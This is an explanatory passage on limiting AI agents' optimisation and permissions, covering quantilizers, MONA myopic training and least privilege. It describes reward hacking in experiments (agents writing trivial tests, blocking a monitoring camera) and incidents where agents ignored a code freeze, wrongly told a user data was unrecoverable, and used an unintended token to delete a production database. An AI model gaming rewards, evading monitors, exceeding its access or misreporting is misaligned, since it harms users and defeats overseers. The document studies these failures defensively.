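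Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies of their own. The first limits the agent's impact by holding every unmentioned attribute constant. If the agent values the mentioned attributes as the principal would with everything else fixed, any gain by its measure is a real gain. But nobody can list everything that has to stay constant. The rule can also be too strict. Files and free space together take up the whole drive, so if the files must stay at 8 terabytes, free space must stay at 2, and the agent can do nothing useful.

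The other remedy is to update the goal interactively. The principal regularly checks the state of the world, then gives the agent a new goal, keeps the old one or switches the agent off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because an agent could destroy a vast amount of something the goal leaves out for a tiny gain in its score, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, one that gives up an attribute the goal leaves out only when doing so yields more of an attribute the goal includes. If the goal always includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity, small improvements by the agent's measure are guaranteed to be real improvements.

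The interval between checks matters because the office manager could stop the agent at (5, 5) if she checked the drive after every step, but the agent would have used up the whole gain before her first check if she waited six steps. The guarantee therefore requires that the agent change the world slowly enough for people to react. It also requires that the agent let the principal change its goal or switch it off, which researchers study in a model called the off-switch game.

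Combining the remedies gives a stronger result. If the goal names only the most and least sensitive attributes at each check, and everything else stays constant, the process converges on the best possible state. Neth objects that the principal would have to measure every attribute and its effect on true value, and people use proxies because they can't do this. He considers a more modest rule, stopping when things get worse. The principal then needs to know only whether things are getting worse, but even that can be hard to tell if the damage is delayed or has several possible causes. The office might not miss its tax records until an audit. The main advantage of a step limit over both rules is that it doesn't require anyone to notice the harm.

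### Quantilizers

Quantilizers are the best-developed proposal for limiting how hard an agent optimises. Jessica Taylor devised them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. An ordinary optimiser picks the action with the highest expected score. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ, which might reflect how likely a person is to take each action. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction *q* (the top 10% for a 0.1-quantilizer), keeping the relative odds that γ gives them.

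Leaving ties aside, an action in the top fraction has probability γ(*a*)/*q*, and all others have probability zero. No action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under γ. So for any harm *c* that is never negative, even one that nobody has identified,

expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm under γ

Suppose one office clerk in 10,000 would delete the records when clearing the drive, at a cost of $1 million. An agent that copies a randomly chosen clerk has an expected loss of $100. A 0.1-quantilizer based on the clerks has an expected loss of at most $1,000, and a 0.01-quantilizer has one of at most $10,000. An agent that always took the top-ranked action might delete the records every time.

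No other method can guarantee the same limit on harm and score better on the stated goal. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that any strategy that makes one action much more likely than it is under γ is vulnerable if that action has a hidden harm. This applies even to an agent penalised for unusual behaviour, because it may still settle on a single action.

The bound depends on the base distribution, so if clerks often delete important records, a quantilizer might do so up to 1/*q* times as often. The bound can also weaken quickly when an agent makes many decisions. If it quantilizes 20 choices separately with *q* = 0.5, a particular sequence of actions can become 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as under γ. The original bound still holds if the harms of separate actions add up. But some harms come from a combination of actions, such as moving the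 only copy of a file to a temporary folder and later emptying that folder. Agents that work for hundreds of rounds have many opportunities for such combinations.

The guarantee covers hidden harms but not hidden benefits. *When to use quantilization* points out that if a goal omits both harms and benefits, and neither has a limit, only plain imitation of γ has any guarantee. If the possible loss is limited and known, full optimisation may be better.

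It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer. In a discussion of an article on risk-averse AI by the research organisation Forethought, one of the article's authors called training a quantilizer an open problem. A simple substitute is to sample ten actions from γ and take the one with the best score. No action can then become more than ten times as likely as it was under γ, because it has only ten chances to appear. This works for moderate values of *q*, but a very small *q* would require a great many samples.

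### Whether the limits are worth their cost

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, rejects quantilizers and similar methods. It argues that they restrict an agent's planning and execution everywhere, even where there is no danger, and that the added safety is unlikely to be worth the restriction. It also warns that myopic training, in which each step gets credit only for its immediate reward, could leave agents unable to plan far ahead.

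We can compare the benefit and harm of a step limit on the drive. Suppose an agent with the right goal stops at the best point, where the value is 3.22, while one that has misread the goal continues to (9, 1), where the value is 2.20. A step limit protects the office from the second agent but may also stop the first before it reaches the best point. The last column gives the share of tasks the agent would have to misread for the limit to do more good than harm on average.

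| Step limit | Value with either goal | Share of misreadings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.22 | any |
| 2 | 3.18 | 4% |
| 1 | 3.04 | 17% |
| 0 | 2.77 | 44% |

A slightly tight limit gives some protection and sacrifices little, but a very tight one makes sense only if the agent is often wrong. The potential damage also matters. If an agent that misread its goal would continue until only 0.1 terabytes of files were left, the one-step limit would be worthwhile once the chance of a misreading reached about 5%, instead of 17%. The same restriction could therefore be sensible for an agent that handles the only copy of the accounts and wasteful for one that sorts files with good backups.

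This partly answers DeepMind's objection to limits that apply everywhere. Taylor suggested using quantilization to keep an agent's impact low in a chosen domain while letting it optimise freely elsewhere. A designer could, for example, restrict deletions tightly and searches hardly at all. But the calculation assumes that whoever bears the burden of the limit also suffers the harm. A company facing unrestricted competitors may drop a limit that would be worthwhile overall.

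### When one action is enough

The drive is a mild example because value declines gradually and every terabyte of files is worth the same. If the first terabyte the agent deleted held the tax records, even a limit of one step would be too loose. Many real actions can do serious damage in one step, such as sending an email to the wrong person or running a command on a live database.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a railway junction where an agent controls a switch for each of two approaching trains. People would most like both trains to go straight, would tolerate one turning, and want above all to avoid both turning, which causes a crash. The agent values the other three settings as people do, but it values the crash most. Moving two switches is enough to cause the crash, so a cap on switch movements tight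 enough to prevent it would also stop much of the agent's ordinary work.

The researchers prove that in a finite world where no state is perfect, a single disagreement between the agent's values and people's can be catastrophic under unlimited optimisation. They prove that such a disagreement exists, but not that training is likely to produce it. They conclude that designs should limit optimisation and mention quantilizers as an example. A quantilizer would help at the junction only if the crash had a low probability under the base distribution.

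A rule against setting both switches to turn would prevent the crash whatever the agent valued. Such a rule limits the kind of action instead of the amount. It also works with a quantilizer, because an action the designer removes from the base distribution has a probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by 1/*q*. But someone has to identify the dangerous setting first. Two switches have four combinations and twenty have more than a million, so a designer who blocks the known disasters still needs a limit on the amount of action for the disasters nobody has listed.

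## Short planning horizons

A cap on the number of actions limits how long an agent can pursue a misread goal. A designer can also try to limit how far ahead the agent plans, so that it doesn't learn to set up a harmful result many steps ahead. Researchers call such an agent myopic, or short-sighted. MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind, aims to produce myopic agents by replacing the agent's own long-range planning with an overseer's judgement.

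### Four meanings of "short-sighted"

"Horizon" covers at least four things, and having one of them doesn't guarantee the others. The simplest is a cap on steps or time while the agent runs, like the one in AuthorizationBench. A cap doesn't make late results count for less than early ones. With 35 turns on the shared drive, an agent could spend 34 moving files into one folder and use the last to delete that folder. It could also write a script that keeps deleting files every night after the harness has stopped the agent.

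Heavy discounting makes late rewards count for less, but with any discount factor above zero, a large enough late reward still outweighs smaller early ones. During training, the developer multiplies a reward that arrives *k* steps later by δ*ᵏ*, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose δ is 0.5 and the agent earns a point for each gigabyte it frees. Deleting one gigabyte of old installers in each of four rounds is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875. Spending three rounds getting access to the accounts archive, then deleting 20 gigabytes of it in the fourth, is worth 20 × 0.125 = 2.5, so the agent would learn to delete the archive files.

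Myopic training sets δ to zero. The first round of the archive plan then earns nothing, and the agent learns to delete installers instead. But this doesn't determine the trained model's goal. Suppose every deletion that earned a point in training also left the drive emptier a month later. A model whose only goal was to earn the next point would score the same as one whose goal was to keep the drive empty permanently, and training could produce either. In his report on scheming AIs, Carlsmith considers developers who deliberately use short training episodes to produce long-term optimisation.

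In the remaining sense, a model with a short planning horizon gives no weight to the future. *Open Problems in Myopia*, a post that Evan Hubinger co-wrote, calls such an agent "time-limited myopic". Its example is an agent that imitates a person and would never imitate badly now to make imitation easier later. Such an agent could still do lasting harm, because it would delete the tax records if that immediately earned it a point.

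### How MONA works

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) divide reward hacking into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. The paper's method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), targets only multi-step hacking, which the researchers consider much harder to detect because early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones or lead to situations that no person has seen before.

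Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose, at step *t*, the action that maximises

*r*ₜ + δ*r*ₜ₊₁ + δ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

up to the end of the task. Here *r*ₜ is the reward for the current step, and the later terms are expected values. A step that earns nothing can still get credit for what it makes possible. Agents learn to plan this way, and they can learn to prepare a hack in the same way. Myopic training keeps only the first term:

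*r*ₜ

An agent trained on this alone might never learn steps that pay off later, such as checking which folders matter before deleting anything. MONA therefore adds a second reward:

*r*ₜ + *a*ₜ

The new term, the approval, is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on people's ratings, or a handwritten formula. The change to the training software is small. The agent still attempts whole tasks, but the software then splits each attempt into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and trains the agent on each step as if it were a complete task.

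In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe this as getting foresight from the reward instead of from optimisation. Suppose training rewards free space and a filter blocks deletions in the accounts folder. An ordinary agent could learn to move the accounts to a temporary folder and empty that folder ten steps later, because the move would get credit for the space it eventually freed. Under MONA, the reward for the move depends only on what the overseer thinks of it at the time. An overseer who sees no point in moving the accounts will give the move little approval, even without suspecting a trick. MONA's main attraction is that it doesn't require anyone to notice the bad behaviour first, as most other remedies do.

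Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014, and MONA turns a similar aim into a training method that researchers can test. MONA also resembles process-based training, in which developers score the individual steps of the work as well as, or instead of, the result. But scoring steps doesn't make training myopic. If the developer then applies ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns steps that look good and also lead to a high final score, and these can include the steps of a hidden hack.

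The paper's main theorem is about which things an agent has an incentive to control. It uses a diagram with arrows from the agent's action to everything it affects, and on to the rewards that count in training. The agent has a control incentive over anything on a path of arrows from its action to a reward that counts. Under ordinary training, these paths run through all later states and rewards, but under MONA they run only through the immediate state, the current reward and the current approval. MONA therefore gives the agent no incentive to influence later states or rewards when it chooses an action.

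The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a useless action look promising. The theorem also doesn't rule out every multi-step hack. An agent can carry one out by accident if the preparatory steps score well on their own. Farquhar and colleagues consider such an agent much less dangerous than one that training has pushed to search for hacks.

The paper also proves that MONA can be competitive. If the approval equals the future reward that some expert would go on to earn, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert from any starting point. If the expert is the best possible, so is the agent. But both results measure success by the reward as written. When that reward is wrong, approval that predicts it perfectly leads the agent back to the behaviour the designer wanted to avoid. MONA's safety therefore depends on an overseer who judges actions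 by what people want, or who at least can't foresee how a hack would earn reward.

### The test-writing experiment

In one experiment, agents based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short Python problems in two steps. An agent first wrote ten tests, each with an input and its expected output, and then wrote the program. A fixed copy of Gemini scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The program's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, with a small penalty for length. An agent could therefore cheat by writing correct but trivial tests.

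The researchers trained agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, using ten random seeds for each. Both methods used the same scores and differed only in whether the program's score also counted towards the test-writing step.

The ordinary agents drifted gradually. By 300 to 400 training steps, they were writing narrower tests. On a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of each word, an ordinary agent tested only single words and the empty string, while a MONA agent also tested whole sentences. By about 500 steps, the ordinary agents typically repeated one trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, the test was a list already in order, so a program that returned its input unchanged passed. Later they settled on repeating one test ten times and writing a program that returned a constant.

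The ordinary agents had high measured scores, but their programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agents had lower measured scores, but their programs did better on the held-back tests. The MONA agents also tried trivial tests during training, but these earned no more reward than thorough ones, so training did not reinforce the habit.

This is good evidence that cutting the link between steps can prevent a hack that no one penalised. It is weaker evidence of how often ordinary training would produce such a hack. Gemini was already so good at these problems that the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave it room to improve. The length penalty also favoured trivial programs. Farquhar and colleagues write that they "jumped through a lot of hoops" to make reward hacking appear and be easy to see.

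In another experiment, on loan applications, ordinary training produced agents that used information they were supposed to ignore, and MONA did not.

### The camera experiment

The researchers studied longer tasks in a much simpler world called Camera Dropbox, a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 points for each move, with a limit of 50 moves. If it first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and earn nearly 2 points instead of nearly 1.

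The researchers computed a policy that did the job as intended, and set the approval for each move to the future value of the resulting position under that policy. They varied how many steps ahead the training optimised. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent did not learn to block the camera. Longer horizons made blocking more common.

The researchers also added random errors to the approval to imitate a poor overseer. Agents then needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, at least one horizon length gave good results without hacking. Agents without any approval needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all, but they avoided hacking better than agents with very inaccurate approval, which suggests that such approval can be worse than none.

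In a modified version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. A designer who knew the length of the shortest hack could choose a horizon just below it, but for a real task nobody would know that length.

The researchers repeated the comparison with neural networks, averaging ten runs of each method, and found the same contrast. They also started MONA from a network that always blocked the camera. The network unlearned the trick in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. This is evidence that MONA does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

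The ideal approval in this world comes from a policy that delivers one box, so it already contains the right goal. A designer who could specify the right goal for a real task could reward it directly. The test-writing experiment is therefore more relevant to a misread goal. Its step scores left out an important part of what the researchers wanted, and MONA still helped.

### When approval depends on results

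MONA works only if the overseer approves actions based on how useful they look in advance. An overseer who waits for the outcome and then approves the steps that led to it is manually passing later reward back to earlier steps. In the drive example, such an overseer would approve moving the accounts to a temporary folder after seeing how much space it had freed.

Farquhar and colleagues tested a less obvious version of this mistake. They had a frozen model finish the task from the current step and used its score as the approval. The agent in training could no longer benefit from coordinating with its own later steps, but it quickly learned to take first steps that led the frozen model to complete the hack.

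The paper ranks six ways of building approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| How the overseer sets the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Judge whether the action helps a plan the overseer could carry out | Excludes plans beyond the overseer's ability |
| Predict how useful the action is if the agent continues | Excludes plans whose point the overseer can't see |
| Ask a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without revealing that it comes from a hack |
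| Have the overseer finish the task, then use the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Have the agent finish the task in a simulator | With a perfect simulator, the incentives are much like those of ordinary training |
| Have the agent finish the task for real | Equivalent to ordinary training |

The researchers expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. Apart from the test with the frozen model, the ranking is mostly conjecture.

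Some feedback from the world may be harmless. In the discussion under the post by Farquhar and colleagues, a co-author recommends letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that a click opens. That should prevent many simple errors. The co-author also expects occasional errors in approval to do little harm. If the task is to book a table and the overseer approves a click on the restaurant's menu, the overseer can approve going back at the next step.

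### Replacing the ideal overseer

Real tasks have no ideal policy from which to compute approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the ideal overseer with a learned one made of two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, and the other that it was part of a hack. Approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

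| | Ordinary training | MONA, ideal approval | MONA, learned approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

Heath took the figures in the first two columns from data that the MONA team had released and did not retrain those agents, so these figures confirm the original contrast only in a limited sense. The last column shows the best of Heath's own runs with a learned approver.

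The absence of hacking in that run is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely gets a box into the hole has little opportunity to cheat. The agent's average true return was −0.363, compared with −0.5 for an agent that wandered for all 50 moves.

Heath also trained the agents very little. The runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, and the best run lasted 1,536, compared with about a million steps in the original experiment. Heath ran most configurations only once, and all of them in the same toy world. With more training, the agent might learn the task safely, or hacking might return. Heath points out that the classifiers could have been too weak to teach the agent anything, in which case MONA's design would not explain the lack of hacking.

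### How large a step should be

MONA does not prevent errors that occur within a single step. In the test-writing experiment, some agents wrote programs that recognised each test's input and returned the expected answer. This hack takes place within the second step, so MONA did not prevent it. The length penalty removed any gain in reward from the hack. A chatbot that learns to flatter users has the same kind of problem, because each flattering reply is rewarded immediately.

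The protection therefore depends on what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues treat a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response that it could react to. That might be one turn of a conversation, one request to a website or, for a coding agent, one command. A session of 300 commands would then need 300 approvals. Many steps this small would be hard to judge in isolation. For example, whether a click on a button is useful depends on what the agent intends to do next.

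A developer can group actions into larger steps. One of the authors suggests in the discussion of their post that a step might contain perhaps 100 clicks or similar actions, in which case the 300-command session would need only three approvals. But a step that large could include writing both the tests and the program, and the hack that MONA prevented in the experiment would become a single-step hack. If one step covers several hours of work, the agent can learn to plan across those hours.

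The paper advises designers to keep each step small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately, and safely below the size at which the agent could do unacceptable damage. If an agent can destroy a live database with one command, no step is small enough to meet the second condition.

A designer can also keep the steps small but let the agent optimise over the next *M* of them, with approval taking over beyond that point:

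*r*ₜ + δ*r*ₜ₊₁ + … + δ*ᴹr*ₜ₊*ᴹ* + *a*ₜ₊*ᴹ*₊₁

Increasing *M* usually makes the agent more capable and also gives it more room for multi-step hacks. Farquhar and colleagues construct an exception, a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91. Looking two steps ahead reveals a tempting reward but not the loss that follows it.

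### Ngo's case against myopic training

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that myopic training has no major safety benefit to justify its cost. He pointed out that any approval signal has an equivalent ordinary reward. Let *A*(*s*, *a*) be the approval for action *a* in situation *s*, and give a far-sighted agent the reward

*R*(*s*, *a*) = *A*(*s*, *a*) − δ max *A*(*s*′, *a*′)

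where *s*′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the actions available there. The agent's best long-term strategy is then to take the most approved action at every step, exactly as a myopic agent would. Since both kinds of training can favour the same behaviour, Ngo saw no reason to expect a myopically trained model to think only one step ahead. Good approval depends on an action's long-term effects, and a model may learn to predict the approval by reasoning about those effects.

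Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, agreed that myopic training probably wouldn't make a model's thinking myopic. He thought the benefit lay in basing rewards on approval. People usually write rewards directly, and a small error in such a reward can make a catastrophic strategy the best one. A small error in approval is much less likely to do so. Shah's example was an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to go round in circles for points. A person judging each action would not have approved of the circling.

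Ngo also thought that relying on approval made the overseer's job too hard. When an agent sends an email, a developer using ordinary training can wait for the reply before rewarding the agent. With myopic training, the overseer has to decide immediately whether the email was a good idea. To train a highly capable agent this way, the overseer would have to predict where its actions lead, and might approve of the agent gaining more access or power because it looked useful. Shah replied that the overseer could be more capable than the agent, for instance a person assisted by AI systems, and that people often judge actions by habit and rules of thumb without predicting their results.

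The later experiments support Ngo on one point. Shah had suggested that the overseer could look at a whole attempt before approving its individual steps. Ngo answered that if a series of actions misled the overseer about the final result, the overseer would then approve all of them. A closely related problem appeared in the frozen-model test, and MONA does not allow approval based on final results.

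Ngo's doubt about how models think remains. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent might reason about its goals within one step and choose an action that commits its later steps to them. Training doesn't reward this but doesn't prevent it. An agent could behave this way without being deceptive if it had misread its task and was conscientiously planning to complete the task as it understood it.

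### Incentives that survive myopic training

Even without that kind of reasoning, agents can learn far-sighted behaviour from a training rule that looks myopic. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with a small game in which an agent cooperates or defects at each step, and its reward depends on both that choice and its previous one.

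| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step, but cooperating raises the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperation stands for any sacrifice of immediate reward for a better position later, which could include preparing a hack. A myopic agent should defect, and with δ set to zero, a basic learning algorithm almost always did.

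The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each agent still learned only from immediate reward, but large groups often ended up cooperating. Agents that habitually cooperated tended to score higher when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them. Larger groups and more frequent comparisons strengthened the effect.

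One algorithm, Q-learning, failed without an outer loop. It estimates the average reward of each action. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But an agent usually repeats its last choice, so it mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time.

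MONA's theorem covers the objective inside training but not the choices developers make around it. A developer who trains several agents myopically, tests them on whole tasks and releases the highest scorer is also running an outer loop. If the test has the same flaw as the original reward, selection can favour an agent that happens to exploit it. Changes to prompts raise a similar problem. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) measures reward hacking in systems where one language model tunes another's prompt to raise a proxy reward. Training the prompted model myopically would not limit the strategies that the other model writes into the prompt.

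Krueger and colleagues propose a partial remedy called context swapping. It moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another agent benefits from its sacrifice. In the small game, this usually reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although cooperation stayed as high as 20% in one setting with ten agents. Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news service, where the outer loop had made the recommender change its users' interests faster and further.

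### Which misreadings MONA can prevent

MONA addresses one of the three sources of misreading, a reward that favours the wrong thing. It helps only if exploiting the reward takes several steps and the overseer sees no value in the early ones. The cleaning robot pushes clutter under a table in one movement, so MONA would help only if the overseer objected to that movement.

MONA does little to prevent an agent from misreading an ambiguous request, because the misreading happens after training. When the office manager asks the agent to clear out the shared drive, a MONA-trained agent could still think she means every old file. Deleting them needs no elaborate plan, and each deletion looks reasonable to anyone who reads the request the same way. Overseers could use approval to teach agents to ask about such requests, but the benefit would come from what they chose to approve, and developers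 could reward asking under ordinary training too.

MONA also doesn't restore an instruction that compaction has removed. Summer Yue's agent didn't need a long-range plan to start deleting her email once it had lost the rule against acting. MONA changes which habits the model learns in training, so unlike a permission rule, it doesn't block any action while the agent is working. The model may not keep to those habits in situations unlike its training.

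### What it costs and whether anyone uses it

A MONA agent does not learn strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee, including some excellent ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and realized only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. In Go the reward is exactly right, so any move that wins is good, however baffling. But when a baffling plan scores well in an office, it could be a discovery or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

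The approvals also take work, and the finished agent will usually score lower than an ordinary one on the reward used in training. A developer needs a separate, trustworthy measure to see whether the agent is actually better, such as the held-back tests in the programming experiment.

"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" advises against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA and recommends better monitoring first. It argues that those systems could do only limited harm and that developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct the reward. It makes an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare, disguised failures and don't trust the monitor to catch them all.

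In the discussion of their post, a reader asked why companies had not already adopted the method. One of the authors declined to speculate but noted that there was not much serious reward hacking at the time. By then, the core team had moved on to other work. Little published research has followed apart from Heath's, and no laboratory appears to have announced that it trained a released model with MONA.

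One reason for the MONA paper's advice has weakened because companies now give agents access to live databases and real inboxes, where mistakes do more harm. However, most known incidents with such agents seem to have come from ambiguous requests, lost instructions or ignored orders. Nothing suggests that the agents were carrying out multi-step hacks learned in training, so MONA would probably not have prevented these incidents.

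## Narrow tools and permissions

Unlike MONA, permissions can stop an action while the agent is working, because the harness or the operating system blocks anything they don't allow. The standard guide for setting permissions is the principle of least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They said the main benefit was limiting the damage from "an accident or error".

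"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" illustrates divided authority with an airline. A reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding clerk can also print the passenger list for his flights. A reservation clerk who misunderstands a caller might cancel the wrong booking, but he can't print the passenger list.

### Least privilege for an agent

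An AI agent's privileges take at least four forms, and a designer can narrow each of them:

- **Tools.** An agent without a deletion tool can't delete files, unless it also has a shell, which can do almost anything.
- **Arguments.** A deletion tool might accept only files in one folder, and a payment tool only amounts below $50.
- **Credentials and networks.** If an agent can read a password or an access token (a string of characters that works like a password), it can do whatever that credential allows.
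- **Reversibility.** A deletion tool might move files to a store from which people can recover them.

A sandbox combines several of these limits by confining the agent's commands to certain files and network addresses.

Two other principles from Saltzer and Schroeder affect whether such limits work. One is to start from no access and list what is allowed. A mistake in that list usually blocks something legitimate, so people notice and fix it, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions lets something through and may go unnoticed for a long time. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, a system that looked for ways around 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. An agent that has misread its task would probably hit fewer bypasses because it isn't looking for them.

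The other principle is complete mediation, which means checking every access to every object. Without it, an agent blocked by one tool can reach the same file through another, as in some of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

### Why permissions hold when the agent is wrong

Let *P* be the set of actions that the permissions allow, and let *H*(*s*) be the harm done by a sequence of actions *s*. Whatever the agent believes about its goal,

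harm ≤ the largest *H*(*s*) for any sequence *s* made up of actions in *P*

The agent's understanding affects which sequence it chooses but can't add an action to *P*, so the designer doesn't have to predict the misreading. Rashidi makes the same point about isolation, which limits the damage from an action regardless of what caused it.

The formula also shows where least privilege fails. Let *N* be the set of actions that the task requires. An agent can finish the task only if *P* includes all of *N*, so the worst case is at least as bad as the worst thing the agent could do with *N* alone. For example, an agent that has to email customers can email the wrong customer. Rashidi observes that access rules determine whether a type of action is permitted, not whether the principal wants this particular action now.

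She and colleagues divide misaligned tool calls into three types: the agent chooses the wrong tool, chooses the right tool with the wrong arguments, or settles on one reading of an underspecified request. If a task involves no payments, leaving out the payment tool prevents the agent from using it by mistake. If the task does involve payments, a list of approved recipients prevents some wrong transfers. Their example of an underspecified request is to "handle" pending payments. Permissions that allow payments won't stop an agent that takes "handle" to mean "pay."

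### Three designs for the shared drive

Suppose the office's shared drive contains 1.5 terabytes of temporary files, with 1 terabyte in a folder called Temp and the rest scattered elsewhere. It also contains 2 terabytes of tax and personnel records. Nobody has opened any of these files for a year, and the agent again thinks it should delete everything that old.

| What the agent may do | Temporary files removed | Records removed |
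|---|---|---|
| Delete anything | 1.5 TB | 2 TB, permanently |
| Delete only inside Temp | 1 TB | None |
| Move anything to a store that keeps it for 30 days | 1.5 TB | 2 TB, recoverable for 30 days |

With full access, the misreading has its full effect. If the agent's account can also reach the backups, the office may lose those too.

The folder limit protects the records, but it also leaves half a terabyte of junk files for someone else to find. It works only if whoever set the limit knew what was in the folder. If a colleague once saved the only copy of a signed contract in Temp, the agent will delete it without exceeding its permissions.

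The recoverable store protects files that nobody thought to list. However, if the store is on the same drive, the agent frees no space for 30 days, which defeats the purpose of the task. Someone also has to notice the loss in time. Suppose people need a particular file at random moments, once a year on average. The chance that anyone looks for it within 30 days is

1 − *e*^(−30/365) ≈ 8%

For a file that people need once a week, the chance is about 99%. The agent has removed the files that people rarely open, so a 30-day store gives little protection against this mistake. Keeping the files for a year would raise the 8% to 63%. Sending the manager a list of the affected folders might work better and cost less, since she would recognise the tax folder's name.

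The designs can also be combined. The agent could be allowed to delete files permanently in Temp but only to move files in other folders. This would free a terabyte immediately and leave time to correct any mistakes with the other files.

A sandbox can now undo an agent's changes to files quickly. Rashidi describes DeltaBox, which saves and restores an agent's state in a few milliseconds by recording only what has changed, and another sandbox whose developers reported a 100% success rate for rollbacks in their own tests. But restoring a sandbox doesn't recall an email or a payment that has already left it. For actions like these, a designer can add a delay or restrict the recipients.

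### Incidents at Replit, PocketOS and Anthropic

The Replit agent ignored a freeze on changes in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who was trying out the product, lost data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent told him he couldn't restore the data, but he did. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the database belonged to a demo app but contained real data, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

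According to the same report, an agent developing an app could destroy live data because Replit was using one database for previews, testing and production. Permission to change the test data was therefore also permission to change the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said in a statement reproduced by NDTV that the company had started to separate development and production databases automatically "to prevent this categorically".

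Fortune reported that Replit also improved its rollback systems and began developing a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit's *Data recovery* now describes how users can return the development database to a checkpoint or the production database to an earlier time, with seven days of history on the Core plan. Separating the databases would protect live data even from an agent that forgot or misunderstood a freeze. It wouldn't protect the development database, which the agent needs to change to do its job.

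The agent in the PocketOS incident of April 2026 had a credential that nobody had meant to give it. PocketOS makes software for car rental firms and other rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a coding agent in the Cursor editor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and its volume-level backups. Abdelwahab, an employee of Railway, which hosted the database, gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a deletion command. Nobody had asked it to delete a database, but in Abdelwahab's account, it decided that the deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated.

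Several permissions were too broad. Railway offered tokens limited to a single project, but this one covered everything in the account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. Anyone who deleted a database volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a command sent directly by a program deleted the volume immediately. The deletion also extended to the backups and made them appear unavailable, although Railway later recovered the data.

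Railway then applied the 48-hour delay to direct commands and delayed the deletion of backups as well. Tom's Hardware reported that the company was also reassessing its token permissions. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) presents the delay as protection against "a runaway script or an overeager agent". Two days is probably long enough to notice the loss of a production database, because customers complain quickly when it disappears. But the delay covers only deletion, so an agent with a token for the whole account could still do other kinds of damage.

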